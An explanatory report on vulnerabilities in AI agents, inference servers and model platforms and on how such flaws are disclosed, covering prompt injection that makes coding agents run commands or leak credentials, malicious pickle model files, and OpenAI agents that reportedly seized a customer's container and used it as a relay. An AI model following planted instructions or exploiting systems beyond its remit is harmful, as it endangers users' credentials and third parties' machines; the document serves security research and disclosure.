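# Security vulnerabilities in AI agents, domain-specific models and model development platforms, and how they are disclosed

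## What is built on a base model, and how software flaws are normally disclosed

Most AI products consist of a general-purpose AI model, called a base model, and what companies have built around it. Developers create domain-specific models by training the base model further on material from one field, such as medicine, finance or programming. They turn a model into an agent by connecting it to tools so that it can run commands, browse or send messages. They do this work on model development platforms, which are the software and hosted services for training, storing, sharing and serving models. Any of these layers can contain vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that an attacker can use to break a system's security. The established practice for vulnerabilities in ordinary software is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix,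 and then publishes. Many AI companies have adopted this practice, but people disagree about how well it suits AI products.

### One product, layer by layer

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. A programmer describes a task, and the agent reads the project's files, changes them and runs commands. In March 2026 its developer released Composer 2, a model specialised for this work. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the model was developed.

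Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has 1.04 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), of which 32 billion are active at each step. Moonshot publishes the parameters, so other companies can build on the model. Cursor then trained it in two stages. The first continued the original training on text prediction, using data that was mostly code. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempted programming tasks in simulated Cursor sessions, and the training software adjusted it according to the quality of its solutions. The resulting model scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 36.0 for plain Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said about a quarter of the total computing effort went into the base model, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding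 tasks* (2026).

A model only produces text. Ordinary software called the harness turns that text into actions and holds the agent's permissions. Composer 2's harness offers tools for reading and editing files, running shell commands, and searching the codebase and the web. The model outputs a tool call, the harness runs the tool and returns the result, and the model's next call depends on that result. A long task can take hundreds of these rounds. Users can add more tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data.

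Cursor trained Composer 2 on a platform that included two open-source packages, Ray and PyTorch, and an in-house system of isolated virtual machines that ran the practice tasks. A separate company, Fireworks AI, ran the model during reinforcement learning. After every training step, Cursor uploaded the changed parameters to cloud storage, and Fireworks's machines fetched them. Moonshot confirmed in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), that Cursor accesses Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks.

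So the parts of this one product belong to Moonshot, Cursor, Fireworks, two open-source projects and whoever runs the outside tools. Cursor's launch announcement didn't mention Kimi, an omission that co-founder Aman Sanger later called "a miss". A researcher who knew of a weakness in Kimi K2.5 could not have learned from the announcement that Composer 2 might have inherited it. The product's ownership also changed when SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026. On 30 November, SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build. It kept the harness, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), and the product's terminal tool now also supports models from Anthropic and Google.

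*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents from public documents. It excluded agents built for a single field, so its figures describe general-purpose products. Nearly all the agents depended on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and only the frontier companies and Chinese developers ran models of their own. Twenty agents supported MCP, and nine let the customer choose among models from different providers. In OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, one company controls both the model and the harness. In HubSpot's Breeze, a builder for business agents, OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot supplies the platform and the customer supplies the configuration. Neither HubSpot nor the customer can fully see the other's part.

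The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of large AI developers, divides security duties similarly. Model developers should work on resistance to prompt injection, which is text that a model follows as an instruction even though the person who wrote it had no authority to instruct the model. Deployers, the companies that serve an agent to users, should isolate the agent and restrict its access. Users decide how many permissions to grant the agent, and the more they grant, the more damage it could do.

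### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard, incident

The people who study these products come from security, safety engineering and machine learning, and they use different terms. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting system, defines four. A flaw is any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of a written or implied policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. An incident is a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The definition of a vulnerability begins with the same words, and the two terms differ only in who uses them. Safety engineers speak of hazards, while security professionals speak of vulnerabilities because they have threats to software in mind.

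A second overlap is between FLARE-AI's *flaw* and the definition of a vulnerability used by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps people who find software vulnerabilities deal with the software's makers. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines vulnerabilities as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". FLARE-AI's definition of a *flaw* is very nearly the same, but also covers safety and the other undesirable effects.

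In practice, a flaw is a vulnerability in the usual security sense if an attacker can exploit it. Suppose a coding agent sometimes deletes folders that its user needs, without anyone interfering. The tendency is a flaw and each deletion is an incident, but neither is a vulnerability. If a stranger can plant text that makes the agent delete a folder, the agent also has a vulnerability, even if nobody has tried it yet. Software security developed its disclosure procedure for vulnerabilities.

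### From private report to public notice

For example, the security company Aim Security privately reported a flaw in Cursor itself on 7 July 2025, according to SC Media. Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025) explains that the harness required approval for the agent to edit certain settings files but not to create new ones. An attacker who could get hidden instructions into the model's input could use this flaw to run commands on the programmer's computer.

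A private report normally starts an embargo, an agreed period during which both sides keep the vulnerability secret. The vendor (the product's maker) first triages the report, which means checking whether it is accurate and the fault can be reproduced, then ranking it against everything else waiting for attention. CERT/CC warns that some reports lack the detail needed to reproduce the problem, and that others describe faults the vendor already knows about. After triage, the vendor develops and tests a fix. Cursor shipped its fix in version 1.3 on 29 July (The Hacker News, 2025), 22 days after the report.

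Next the vulnerability needs a shared name. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a number in a public catalogue that scanners and security teams use to track known vulnerabilities. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors the catalogue and the non-profit MITRE runs it. Authorised bodies each issue numbers for an agreed range of products. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* lists vendors, open-source projects, coordination centres, bug bounty firms and research groups among these bodies. A published record needs only the number, a prose description and one public reference. GCVE's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025) shows that GitHub issued the number for the Cursor vulnerability.

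The CVSS score measures a fault's severity on a scale from 0 to 10, combining how easily an attacker can exploit it with how much damage can follow. The settings-file fault scored 8.6. Another fault, in a test version of Cursor's command-line tool, allowed a hostile project to run an attacker's command as soon as the victim opened the project. It scored 8.8, rated "high" in *CVE-2025-64109* (2025), an entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute.

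The last document is the advisory, a public notice that names the vulnerability, the affected versions and the remedy. The advisory that Aim expected had not yet appeared on Cursor's security page when SC Media wrote about the fault, but the CVE record from early August links to one. News coverage gave the fix as version 1.3, whereas Tenable lists every version below 1.3.9 as affected, so a customer who relied on the news could have stopped updating too soon.

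Finders who cannot reach a vendor, or who face several at once, can ask a coordinator for help. CERT/CC has done this since it was founded in 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. It first examines the report, and may decline a valid one because the severity is low or its staff have no time. If it accepts, CERT/CC contacts the vendor and plans to publish, typically 45 days after it first tries to make contact. It helps to develop and test the fix, alerts downstream vendors (companies whose own products contain the faulty component), assigns a CVE identifier if no vendor will, and circulates a draft notice a week or two before publication. If the vendor never answers, CERT/CC sends a reminder and then publishes anyway. The reporter is free to go public at any time.

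After publication, customers still have to install the fix, and many are slow to do so. CISA therefore keeps a shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which it set up in 2021, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. CISA lists a flaw only if it has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and there is a clear remedy. Failed attacks and attacks on decoy machines count as evidence, but a researcher's demonstration does not.

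US federal civilian agencies must fix vulnerabilities in the catalogue within set times. A directive that CISA (2026) announced in June now sets priorities by how exposed the machine is, whether the vulnerability is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate its use, and how much they gain by it. Agencies must fix the most urgent cases within three days. CyberScoop, citing Verizon's annual report on data breaches, reports that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before, and took a median of 43 days to do so.

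### The quarrel behind the procedure

Publishing a vulnerability immediately warns users and embarrasses the vendor into acting, but it also informs attackers before a fix exists. Keeping it secret until the vendor is ready avoids that but gives the vendor little reason to hurry. The normal disclosure procedure is a compromise between people who weighed these dangers differently.

On 3 October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced a new disclosure policy on Bugtraq, a mailing list for security researchers. From 9 October, it would publish each vulnerability 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for cases such as active attacks. Route Fifty (2000) described this as "fuller, though not total" disclosure. Government Technology reported that CERT/CC continued to withhold exploits, the working code that shows how to use a vulnerability.

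CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still gives the reasoning behind its 45-day disclosure deadline. Forty-five days is already hard for a large organisation to meet, and a shorter deadline would not realistically speed up the fix. Never disclosing flaws also fails, because finders who see no responsible way to publish often feel that they must go public themselves to make the vendor act.

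The 90-day limit that many people now treat as customary came later, after letting vendors set the disclosure date had worked poorly. Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, explains that its researchers had done this for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Meanwhile, evidence grew that attackers were finding many of the same flaws, so the flaws were often not secret even when only the finder and vendor were supposed to know. The team now gives vendors 90 days to release a fix. If they do, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users can install it first. If they don't, it publishes the details at the deadline, or up to 14 days later if a fix is nearly ready. When a vulnerability is already under attack, vendors get seven days.

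By July 2025 Google Project Zero had set its 90-day deadline on 2,131 vulnerabilities and had published 95 of them without a patch. Since the grace period began in 2015, vendors had fixed 1,629 of 1,927 within 90 days and another 238 within the extra fortnight. These are the team's own figures, and vendors probably read a report from Google sooner than one from an unknown researcher. The team acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of others that had no deadline. Still, the figures show that vendors can usually meet a 90-day deadline when they must. The deadline was still in force in November 2026, when the team's *Reporting Transparency* listed faults reported to Apple on 30 October with an expiry date of 28 January 2027.

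### What the procedure takes for granted

These disclosure practices work best when the vulnerability has an identifiable owner, sits in a numbered version, can be reproduced, and can be fixed with a patch. Ordinary software meets these conditions often enough, though not always. Modern programs contain components from many companies, which is why CERT/CC has rules for downstream vendors, and Project Zero allowed 216 days before disclosure of the processor faults Spectre and Meltdown. AI developers have adopted many of the same practices. Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of the 30 agents they studied were covered by a bug bounty (a standing offer to pay for reports) or a disclosure programme.

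In the Cursor case, the permission check was missing from Cursor's own harness, so Cursor was clearly responsible for the flaw and could add the check. It is harder to assign responsibility for the model's tendency to follow planted text, which could come from Moonshot's base model, Cursor's further training, or both. The planted text also arrives through a tool that may belong to a third party.

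The affected version is harder to specify for an AI system than for ordinary software. A scanner can use a version range such as "below 1.3.9" to flag exactly the affected installations. But Claude comes in several model families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product, such as Cursor. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know all of this to fix a flaw, yet most reporting forms identify the model only by name. Hosting does make fixes faster to install, because a company that runs its own service is both vendor and deployer in CERT/CC's terms and can install a fix for every customer without waiting 43 days for them to do it.

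Reproducing a flaw is less certain when a model is involved. In Cursor's formal description of its agent, each action is drawn at random from the probabilities that the model assigns to possible actions. The same planted text may therefore succeed on one run and fail on the next, so an analyst's two failed attempts do not show that the report is wrong.

A new release can permanently fix a gap in permissions, but the Frontier Model Forum considers defences against prompt injection still immature and advises developers not to rely on detection alone. CISA's catalogue excludes vulnerabilities that have no clear remedy, however often attackers exploit them.

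## Four views on how these flaws should be handled

Security researchers, AI companies and governments disagree about how to handle flaws that fit the disclosure procedure badly. Some want AI companies to follow the procedure anyway. Others argue that no update can reliably stop a model from following instructions planted by an attacker, so designers should limit the damage the model can do. Researchers who study harms beyond security want one reporting system for every kind of AI flaw, and some governments want public authorities to organise tests and learn of flaws early. Much of the disagreement is about agents, because an agent that reads a malicious web page or email can hand over a password.

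### They are software vulnerabilities

CISA staff took this position as early as 2023, when Lai and Spring wrote in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* that "AI is a type of software system" and that its engineers must therefore adopt CVE identifiers. They also wanted published lists of software components to include AI models and the data behind them. Such a list would have shown Cursor's customers that Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5.

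Lai and Spring accepted that some problems are unique to AI. For example, someone can alter what a car's cameras see so that its software misclassifies an object. But they thought such problems mattered mainly in products that were otherwise secure, since an attacker who wants to change a model's output can also break into the computer that runs it. That was reasonable in 2023, but it is less convincing for agents, because planting text in an email is much easier than breaking into a computer.

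A more recent argument is based on the damage these flaws can do. The security researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University got coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub to reveal access credentials. The companies paid for the reports but issued no identifiers or advisories. Guan told Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, that some users were still on a vulnerable version: "If they don't publish an advisory, those users may never know they are vulnerable". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, someone who steals a credential through prompt injection can do "exactly the same damage" as someone who exploits a buffer overflow, a familiar kind of memory error. The customer needs to replace the credential either way, and a scanner can't flag a flaw that has no identifier.

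CERT/CC has already applied the ordinary procedure to an agent. MS-Agent is a software package for building agents, made by ModelScope, a Chinese platform for sharing models. An attacker could put text containing commands where the agent would read it, and the agent would pass those commands to the tool that runs them. VPNCentral's *MS-Agent vulnerability could let attackers hijack AI agents and run system commands* lists the flaw as CVE-2026-2256, affecting versions 1.6.0rc1 and earlier. CERT/CC published its notice without obtaining a patch or a statement from the vendor. In the notice, reposted in *CERT Recently Published Vulnerability Notes*, it recommended steps that users could take without a new version: running MS-Agent only in trusted environments, isolating it, and permitting a fixed list of commands instead of trying to block the dangerous ones.

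An identifier may also mean less than vendors fear. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Ray Carney of Tenable said that a record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but not whether an organisation should deal with it first. The forum was about the many ordinary bugs that AI tools now find, but his point also applies to flaws in AI products.

### The model is behaving as models do

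Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older, preventable problem. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the resemblance is dangerous. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a box on a website, and the site pastes it into a query that the database runs. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the query's commands separate from the visitor's text, so the database never treats that text as a command.

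A language model receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's document as one stretch of text, with no separation between them, and predicts what comes next. If a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve the application, the model may follow it.

David C prefers to compare the model with a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can fix this flaw in ordinary software, but language models, he writes, are "inherently confusable", so some risk will remain whatever developers do. He advises them to limit the model's actions with ordinary code around it. He also favours a rule that while a model processes somebody's material, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent sorting email from strangers would then have no tools that a stranger shouldn't use. If an organisation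 cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

OpenAI has a similar outlook. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the agent in its web browser, the company wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), it reported that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up access. Yet OpenAI keeps patching. After internal tests uncovered a new class of attacks, it moved all Atlas users to a newly trained model that was evidently safer than the old one, though still not completely safe.

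NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model should get a CVE identifier only if it has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks security, and if the problem is particular to that model, so that the identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks models almost never meet either condition. A CVE for the tendency to follow planted instructions would cover practically every language model, and customers looking for a fixed version wouldn't find one. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model that an attacker has sabotaged through its training data, because the damaged model is a distinct file that people can track.

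OpenAI (2025) decides which vulnerabilities get identifiers based on who has to act. It generally assigns them to vulnerabilities in software that it distributes, including those that users must act to resolve, and generally not to faults on its own servers. It sends jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) and invented answers to other reporting channels. OpenAI doesn't mention prompt injection in this policy, so it is unclear whether planted text that makes an agent leak a file counts as a security fault or as model behaviour.

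Companies that sell models have an interest in keeping those models out of a public catalogue of faults, though NVIDIA also makes some of the software that it would give identifiers to instead. The people who run the catalogue partly agree with NVIDIA. In October 2025 a working group told the CVE Board (2025) that most problems arise in the applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. But the group was drafting guidance on when such problems, including prompt injection, should receive an identifier. David C, who calls prompt injection a class of vulnerability, does not argue for withholding identifiers either.

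### AI flaws are wider than security

Suppose a medical model recommends adult doses for children whenever the doctor leaves out the patient's age. Nobody has attacked the model, so the flaw doesn't belong in the CVE catalogue, but every hospital that uses the model needs to know about it. In *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) described the reporting of harm from AI as "ad hoc" and proposed disclosing flaws through a process modelled on the one for vulnerabilities.

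Ghosh is also a lead author of FLARE-AI (Longpre and colleagues), which explains what goes wrong without such a process. Even experienced AI researchers have trouble finding out where to report a flaw, and developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report. Many people post jailbreaks on social media instead, sometimes irresponsibly. Each company also decides for itself which flaws it accepts. Google's vulnerability programme, for instance, accepts only three of its four categories of prompt attack. The same flaw can affect many companies' models, but the company that receives a report doesn't normally pass it on, so the finder has to contact each of the others.

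Longpre and colleagues therefore want a single form that accepts flaws of every kind and can send one report to several recipients. One of the group, Nathan Butters, belongs to the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, which runs a public database of AI flaws. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project, directs threat analysis at the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, she points out that someone who finds a problem in one model isn't checking whether other vendors' products share it, which a coordinator can do.

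People who hold this view also want protection for testers, because a reporting form is of little use if testers are afraid to look for flaws. Probing a model for dangerous behaviour can break the company's terms of use, so a tester risks a lawsuit or a closed account. In 2024 Longpre and other researchers asked AI developers for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith.

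The main difficulty with such a broad system is the number of reports it would receive. Participants in the CVE Program's July forum, who were dealing only with security vulnerabilities, complained of duplicate reports, false positives and workloads they could hardly sustain. A system that accepts reports of every kind of harm and copies each one to several organisations could make this worse. Longpre and colleagues found a related problem when they consulted 49 experts. People who report flaws wanted short forms, but people who receive the reports wanted enough detail to assess them.

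### Public authorities should organise tests and hear early

A vendor hears mainly about vulnerabilities in its own products, and it has a reason to keep quiet about those it has no fix for yet. Lawmakers in China and the EU have concluded that governments should be told about vulnerabilities too. Chinese rules from 2021 give makers of network products two days to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act gives manufacturers 24 hours to send a first warning once they learn that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. Both laws cover software in general. For AI in particular, Chinese regulators have organised a crowd test, in which many outsiders tested named products for a limited time.

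An authority can compare reports from companies that don't talk to each other, and can warn hospitals or power companies before a flaw becomes public. It can also impose duties on firms that would never join a voluntary scheme. These powers could be especially useful for AI, because dozens of products from unconnected companies may be built on the same base model. The United States may move partly in this direction, since federal initiatives have called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, and Carnegie Mellon University expects CERT/CC to be part of that reporting chain.

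The main worry is that the intelligence services of a government that holds reports of unfixed vulnerabilities may want to use them. The collection would also be worth stealing. These risks last until the flaws are fixed, and some AI flaws may never be fixed completely. Early notice can still help in those cases, because operators can cut an agent's permissions while they wait.

### Where the views are compatible

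Guan largely agrees with David C about the cause of these flaws and how to limit them. Guan (2026) wrote in *Comment and Control* that the injected text "is not a bug; it is context that the agent is designed to process". He compares prompt injection with phishing and advises companies to give an agent only the tools and credentials that its job requires, which is close to the NCSC's advice. He also argues that vendors should publish advisories to warn their users in the meantime.

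Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee Security, offers a way to reconcile advisories with NVIDIA's objection. He tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and told Help Net Security that prompt injection "was just the delivery mechanism" (*An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*). The vulnerabilities lay in the harness, which approved one step as safe and then let a later step use the result without checking again. Google's harness also failed to enforce a restriction that the operator had set. Google published an advisory with the maximum CVSS score, without anyone having to decide whether the model itself was faulty.

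This works less well when the vendor thinks the harness is working as intended. Anthropic told Guan that its tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", and GitHub called his finding a known "architectural limitation". Users who never read the documentation would not learn from either reply that a stranger could take their credentials.

A common reporting system can also pass reports to the ordinary one. McIlvenny says CERT/CC can issue CVE identifiers for reports that arrive through FLARE-AI, and the same report can go to a government agency. A report of a flaw that involves no attacker could go to an incident database instead.

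### The questions that divide them

The first disagreement is about whether each layer has new kinds of weaknesses. Lai and Spring would expect mostly familiar faults, and NVIDIA gives an example from model development platforms, where some file formats let an attacker's code run when a program loads a model. That is a fault in the loading software. David C thinks prompt injection is fundamentally different. Both views could be right about different layers.

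Whether a patch can remove a weakness depends partly on what the patch is meant to fix. Meged says each of Anthropic's fixes closed the hole he had reported, but he also learned from each one where to look next. That could mean Anthropic was gradually eliminating the holes, or that there would always be more to find.

People who agree on both points can still disagree about what deserves an advisory. NVIDIA wants advisories to cover distinct weaknesses that somebody can fix. OpenAI asks whether the fault is in software that it distributes, and by that standard the tools that Guan's users had kept at old versions seem to qualify. CERT/CC published its MS-Agent notice even though the only remedy at the time was to use the product more cautiously.

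Another choice is who should test. OpenAI's automated attacker can read the private reasoning of the agent it attacks, which outsiders can't do. But outsiders don't work for the company whose product is at fault, and they try things its staff haven't thought of. Governments can have many testers examine many products at once, though they choose which products to examine and how much to publish.

Who must be told about a flaw depends on how far it spreads. If the fault is in one harness, a report to the vendor is enough. If it comes from a base model, the companies that built on that model need to know, but the finder often can't identify them. Including governments that want early reports would make more help available, but the details could also leak from more places.

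Finally, people disagree about how soon flaws should be made public. If no complete fix is coming, a longer embargo mostly prevents customers from protecting themselves, but publication can give attackers a method that keeps working.

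## Weaknesses in model development platforms

Nearly everything on model development platforms except the models is ordinary code, so the platforms are a good test of Lai and Spring's claim that AI is a type of software system. Most of the known faults support the claim, since programmers had made the same mistakes in other software for decades. Some features of the platforms make these mistakes more harmful, but it is less clear whether this makes them a new kind of weakness.

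### Model files that run code

Opening a model file can be unsafe because many of these files contain more than the numbers that make up a trained model. PyTorch, one of the packages that Cursor used to train Composer 2, traditionally saves models in pickle, a storage format that comes with the Python programming language. Pickle stores an object's data together with instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python carries out those instructions when it opens the file. An attacker can write different instructions, so opening a malicious pickle file can run any Python code the attacker chooses, as CERT/CC explained in a March 2026 notice. The code runs during loading, even if the victim never uses the model, and it has the same access as the program that loads the file.

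Python's documentation advises people to open only pickle files they trust. This advice is hard to follow on Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model and users routinely try models from people they have never heard of.

Developers have tried changing both the file format and the software that loads it. Hugging Face created a format called safetensors, in which a file begins with a short list giving the type, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. A program reads the list and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no place for instructions, so loading a file does not run any code from it.

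PyTorch instead changed its loader, which still opens pickle files but has a "weights-only" setting that programmers can switch on. According to BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework*, this setting was supposed to restrict loading to simple data, such as lists, dictionaries and tensors (tables of numbers).

In April 2025, PyTorch's developers published CVE-2025-32434, a flaw found by Ji'an Zhou that let a model file run code even with weights-only loading switched on. According to the advisory, reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, PyTorch's documentation had called this way of loading safe, so users who relied on it to open strangers' files were exposed. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives the flaw a CVSS score of 9.3 and lists versions up to and including 2.5.1 as affected; version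 2.6.0 fixed it.

That was an ordinary bug, and a patch fixed it, but software built on PyTorch can reintroduce the danger. SGLang is an open-source inference server, a program that runs a trained model and answers requests to it. On 30 July 2026 CERT/CC reported that SGLang could fall back to loading a model's parameters from a Hugging Face repository with the weights-only restriction switched off. Another part of SGLang blocked a list of dangerous operations to make pickle safe, but the list was incomplete. CERT/CC had warned users of MS-Agent against the same approach of blocking listed operations.

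Safetensors avoids these problems for the parameters, but it doesn't protect people who run the scripts that a model's repository often includes. In May 2026, a Hugging Face repository imitating OpenAI's Privacy Filter contained a Python loader that fetched a program for stealing browser sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and login keys from Windows computers. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reports that the repository reached the top of the platform's trending list and had about 244,000 downloads before its removal. The download count doesn't show how many people ran the loader.

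A file format also cannot show whether a model's weights are trustworthy. Someone who sabotages a model during training can still save it in safetensors, and it will load safely and then misbehave. Such sabotage is the only case in which NVIDIA would consider giving a model its own CVE identifier.

### The same fault in several servers

Pickle also creates vulnerabilities in inference servers. A large model often runs across several processes or machines, which have to exchange data quickly. In 2024 Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack exchanged this data through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, using a convenience function that unpickles each message as it arrives. The server didn't check who had sent the message, so anyone who could reach the network port could run code on the machine by sending a malicious pickle.

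Meta fixed the fault, and Oligo then found nearly the same code in servers from other organisations. Oligo Security, which named the pattern ShadowMQ, traced it to copying. Developers had taken whole files from each other's projects, sometimes line for line. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with a comment that its authors had adapted it from vLLM, another open-source server, and Modular's Max Server had borrowed from both. When Oligo published its findings in November 2025, the projects had got this far:

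| Project | Fixed | CVE identifier | What the developers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | October 2024 | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data |
| vLLM | May 2025 | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine without the fault the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | May 2025 | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check that messages come from a sender with a secret key |
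| Modular Max Server | June 2025 | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
| SGLang | Incomplete | None listed | Partial fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | No | None listed | Nothing |

Vulnerabilities in copied code are usually harder to disclose than those in shared libraries. A scanner can find a shared library's name and version in every product that includes it, but a flaw in a file copied into five products needs a separate report and fix for each, and usually a separate identifier. Meta's fix did not fix vLLM, and a company running SGLang had no reason to read an advisory about Llama Stack. Even people who read about the Meta flaw would have found two severity scores for it, 6.3 (medium) and 9.3 (critical), both listed in The Hacker News (2025).

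Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet and said that some clearly belonged to inference servers in commercial use. The total doesn't show how many inference servers are vulnerable, because plenty of other software uses ZeroMQ and an open connection isn't necessarily vulnerable. Oligo sells a product that detects such attacks, but its warning about SGLang was correct.

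In March 2026 CERT/CC published two more SGLang vulnerabilities of the same type. Both let a stranger run code by sending a pickle message to a server with certain optional features switched on. Orca Security, whose researcher had found them, said SGLang's maintainers had not responded and there was no official patch. By 7 April CERT/CC had updated its notice to say that version 0.5.10 fixed them. In May, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) described three more flaws, again with no patch and no reply from the maintainers. In a notice of 30 July, CERT/CC added another six and said the maintainers had begun replacing pickle with msgpack across the project, but that SGLang still used pickle by default for messages between its processes.

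According to Oligo, SGLang's page lists xAI, NVIDIA, Microsoft Azure and Cursor among its adopters. Several large companies therefore depend on a volunteer-style project that CERT/CC has trouble contacting. They are not necessarily exposed, since the flaws mostly matter when strangers can reach the server.

Some vulnerabilities in inference servers come from the components they use rather than from copied code. In CVE-2026-22778, vLLM responded to an invalid image with an error message that revealed a memory address. An attacker could combine that address with a memory error in a video-decoding library that vLLM used to run code on the server. Image and video decoders have long had memory errors of this kind, and vLLM became exposed to them when it began accepting images and video.

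### Servers without a login

Many tools for training and serving models began as research software for private networks, where everyone who could connect was a colleague, so their developers often left out a login or made it optional. The maker of Ray, another of the packages used to build Composer 2, disputes that Ray's lack of a login is a vulnerability, because it instructs users in the documentation to keep Ray on a private network.

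The consequences are worst in tools designed to run code. In a visual agent builder, for instance, a user draws an agent's steps as a diagram and can add small programs, which the server runs. If the server accepts programs from people who haven't logged in, an attacker can use this feature to run their own code. Attackers have broken into servers running Langflow, one of these builders, by getting it to run code without a login.

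Attackers can also steal the model from an open inference server. One of the SGLang flaws that CERT/CC published on 30 July affected servers whose operators had set no access keys. A stranger could copy all of the model's parameters to their own machine by using two server functions meant for transferring parameters between machines. For a company whose main asset is a specialised model, this could be worse than losing control of the server. If operators had set only an administrator's key, anyone could read the access keys on a page of server information.

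CERT/CC advises keeping these servers off untrusted networks, segmenting the network, and disabling unused functions. Operators can do all of this without a patch, but only if they know the server is there and that it is open.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 took advantage of an application that a customer of the cloud platform Modal had put online without requiring a login. The application was for a hacking benchmark, CyberGym. OpenAI reported that one of its agents exploited it, took full control of the customer's container (an isolated compartment in which a program runs), and used the container as a relay for attacks elsewhere. Modal confirmed that its own platform and the isolation between customers had not been breached.

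### Customers and agents on shared machines

Companies that host models run many customers' models on the same machines because graphics processors are expensive and most models are idle much of the time. This is safe only if each customer's code is isolated from other customers' code. Cloud providers have dealt with this problem for years, but a company that hosts models also has to assume that any model it loads may contain an attacker's program.

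In 2024, researchers at the security company Wiz uploaded a malicious pickle model to Hugging Face and asked the platform to run it. Their code escaped its intended limits and obtained credentials for the surrounding cluster (a group of machines managed together), which could have let them reach other customers' models. On Replicate, another hosting service, they uploaded a model packaged with their own code and found that it shared a network with the queue of customers' requests. They could have read or altered other customers' prompts and the answers to them. Both companies fixed the problems before Wiz published its findings.

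Google's Dialogflow CX, a service for building customer-service chatbots, had a milder flaw of the same kind. Developers can add pieces of Python, called Code Blocks, to a chatbot's conversation. Google runs the Code Blocks of all agents in one customer's project in a single shared environment. In *Rogue Agent* (2026), the security company Varonis describes finding that a Code Block could overwrite the system file that ran every other agent's Code Blocks. An attacker could use a replacement file to read whole conversations as they happened and make the chatbots say anything, such as asking a customer to re-enter a password.

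The attacker needed permission to edit at least one agent in the project. The Hacker News (2026) concluded that this requirement limited realistic attackers to dishonest insiders and people who had hijacked a developer's account. Unlike the attacks that Wiz demonstrated, this one stayed within a single customer's project. But the edit permission, which appeared to allow only text changes, also let its holder run code. A company might therefore let a junior contractor edit its chatbot for store opening hours without realising that the contractor could also read conversations with its insurance chatbot.

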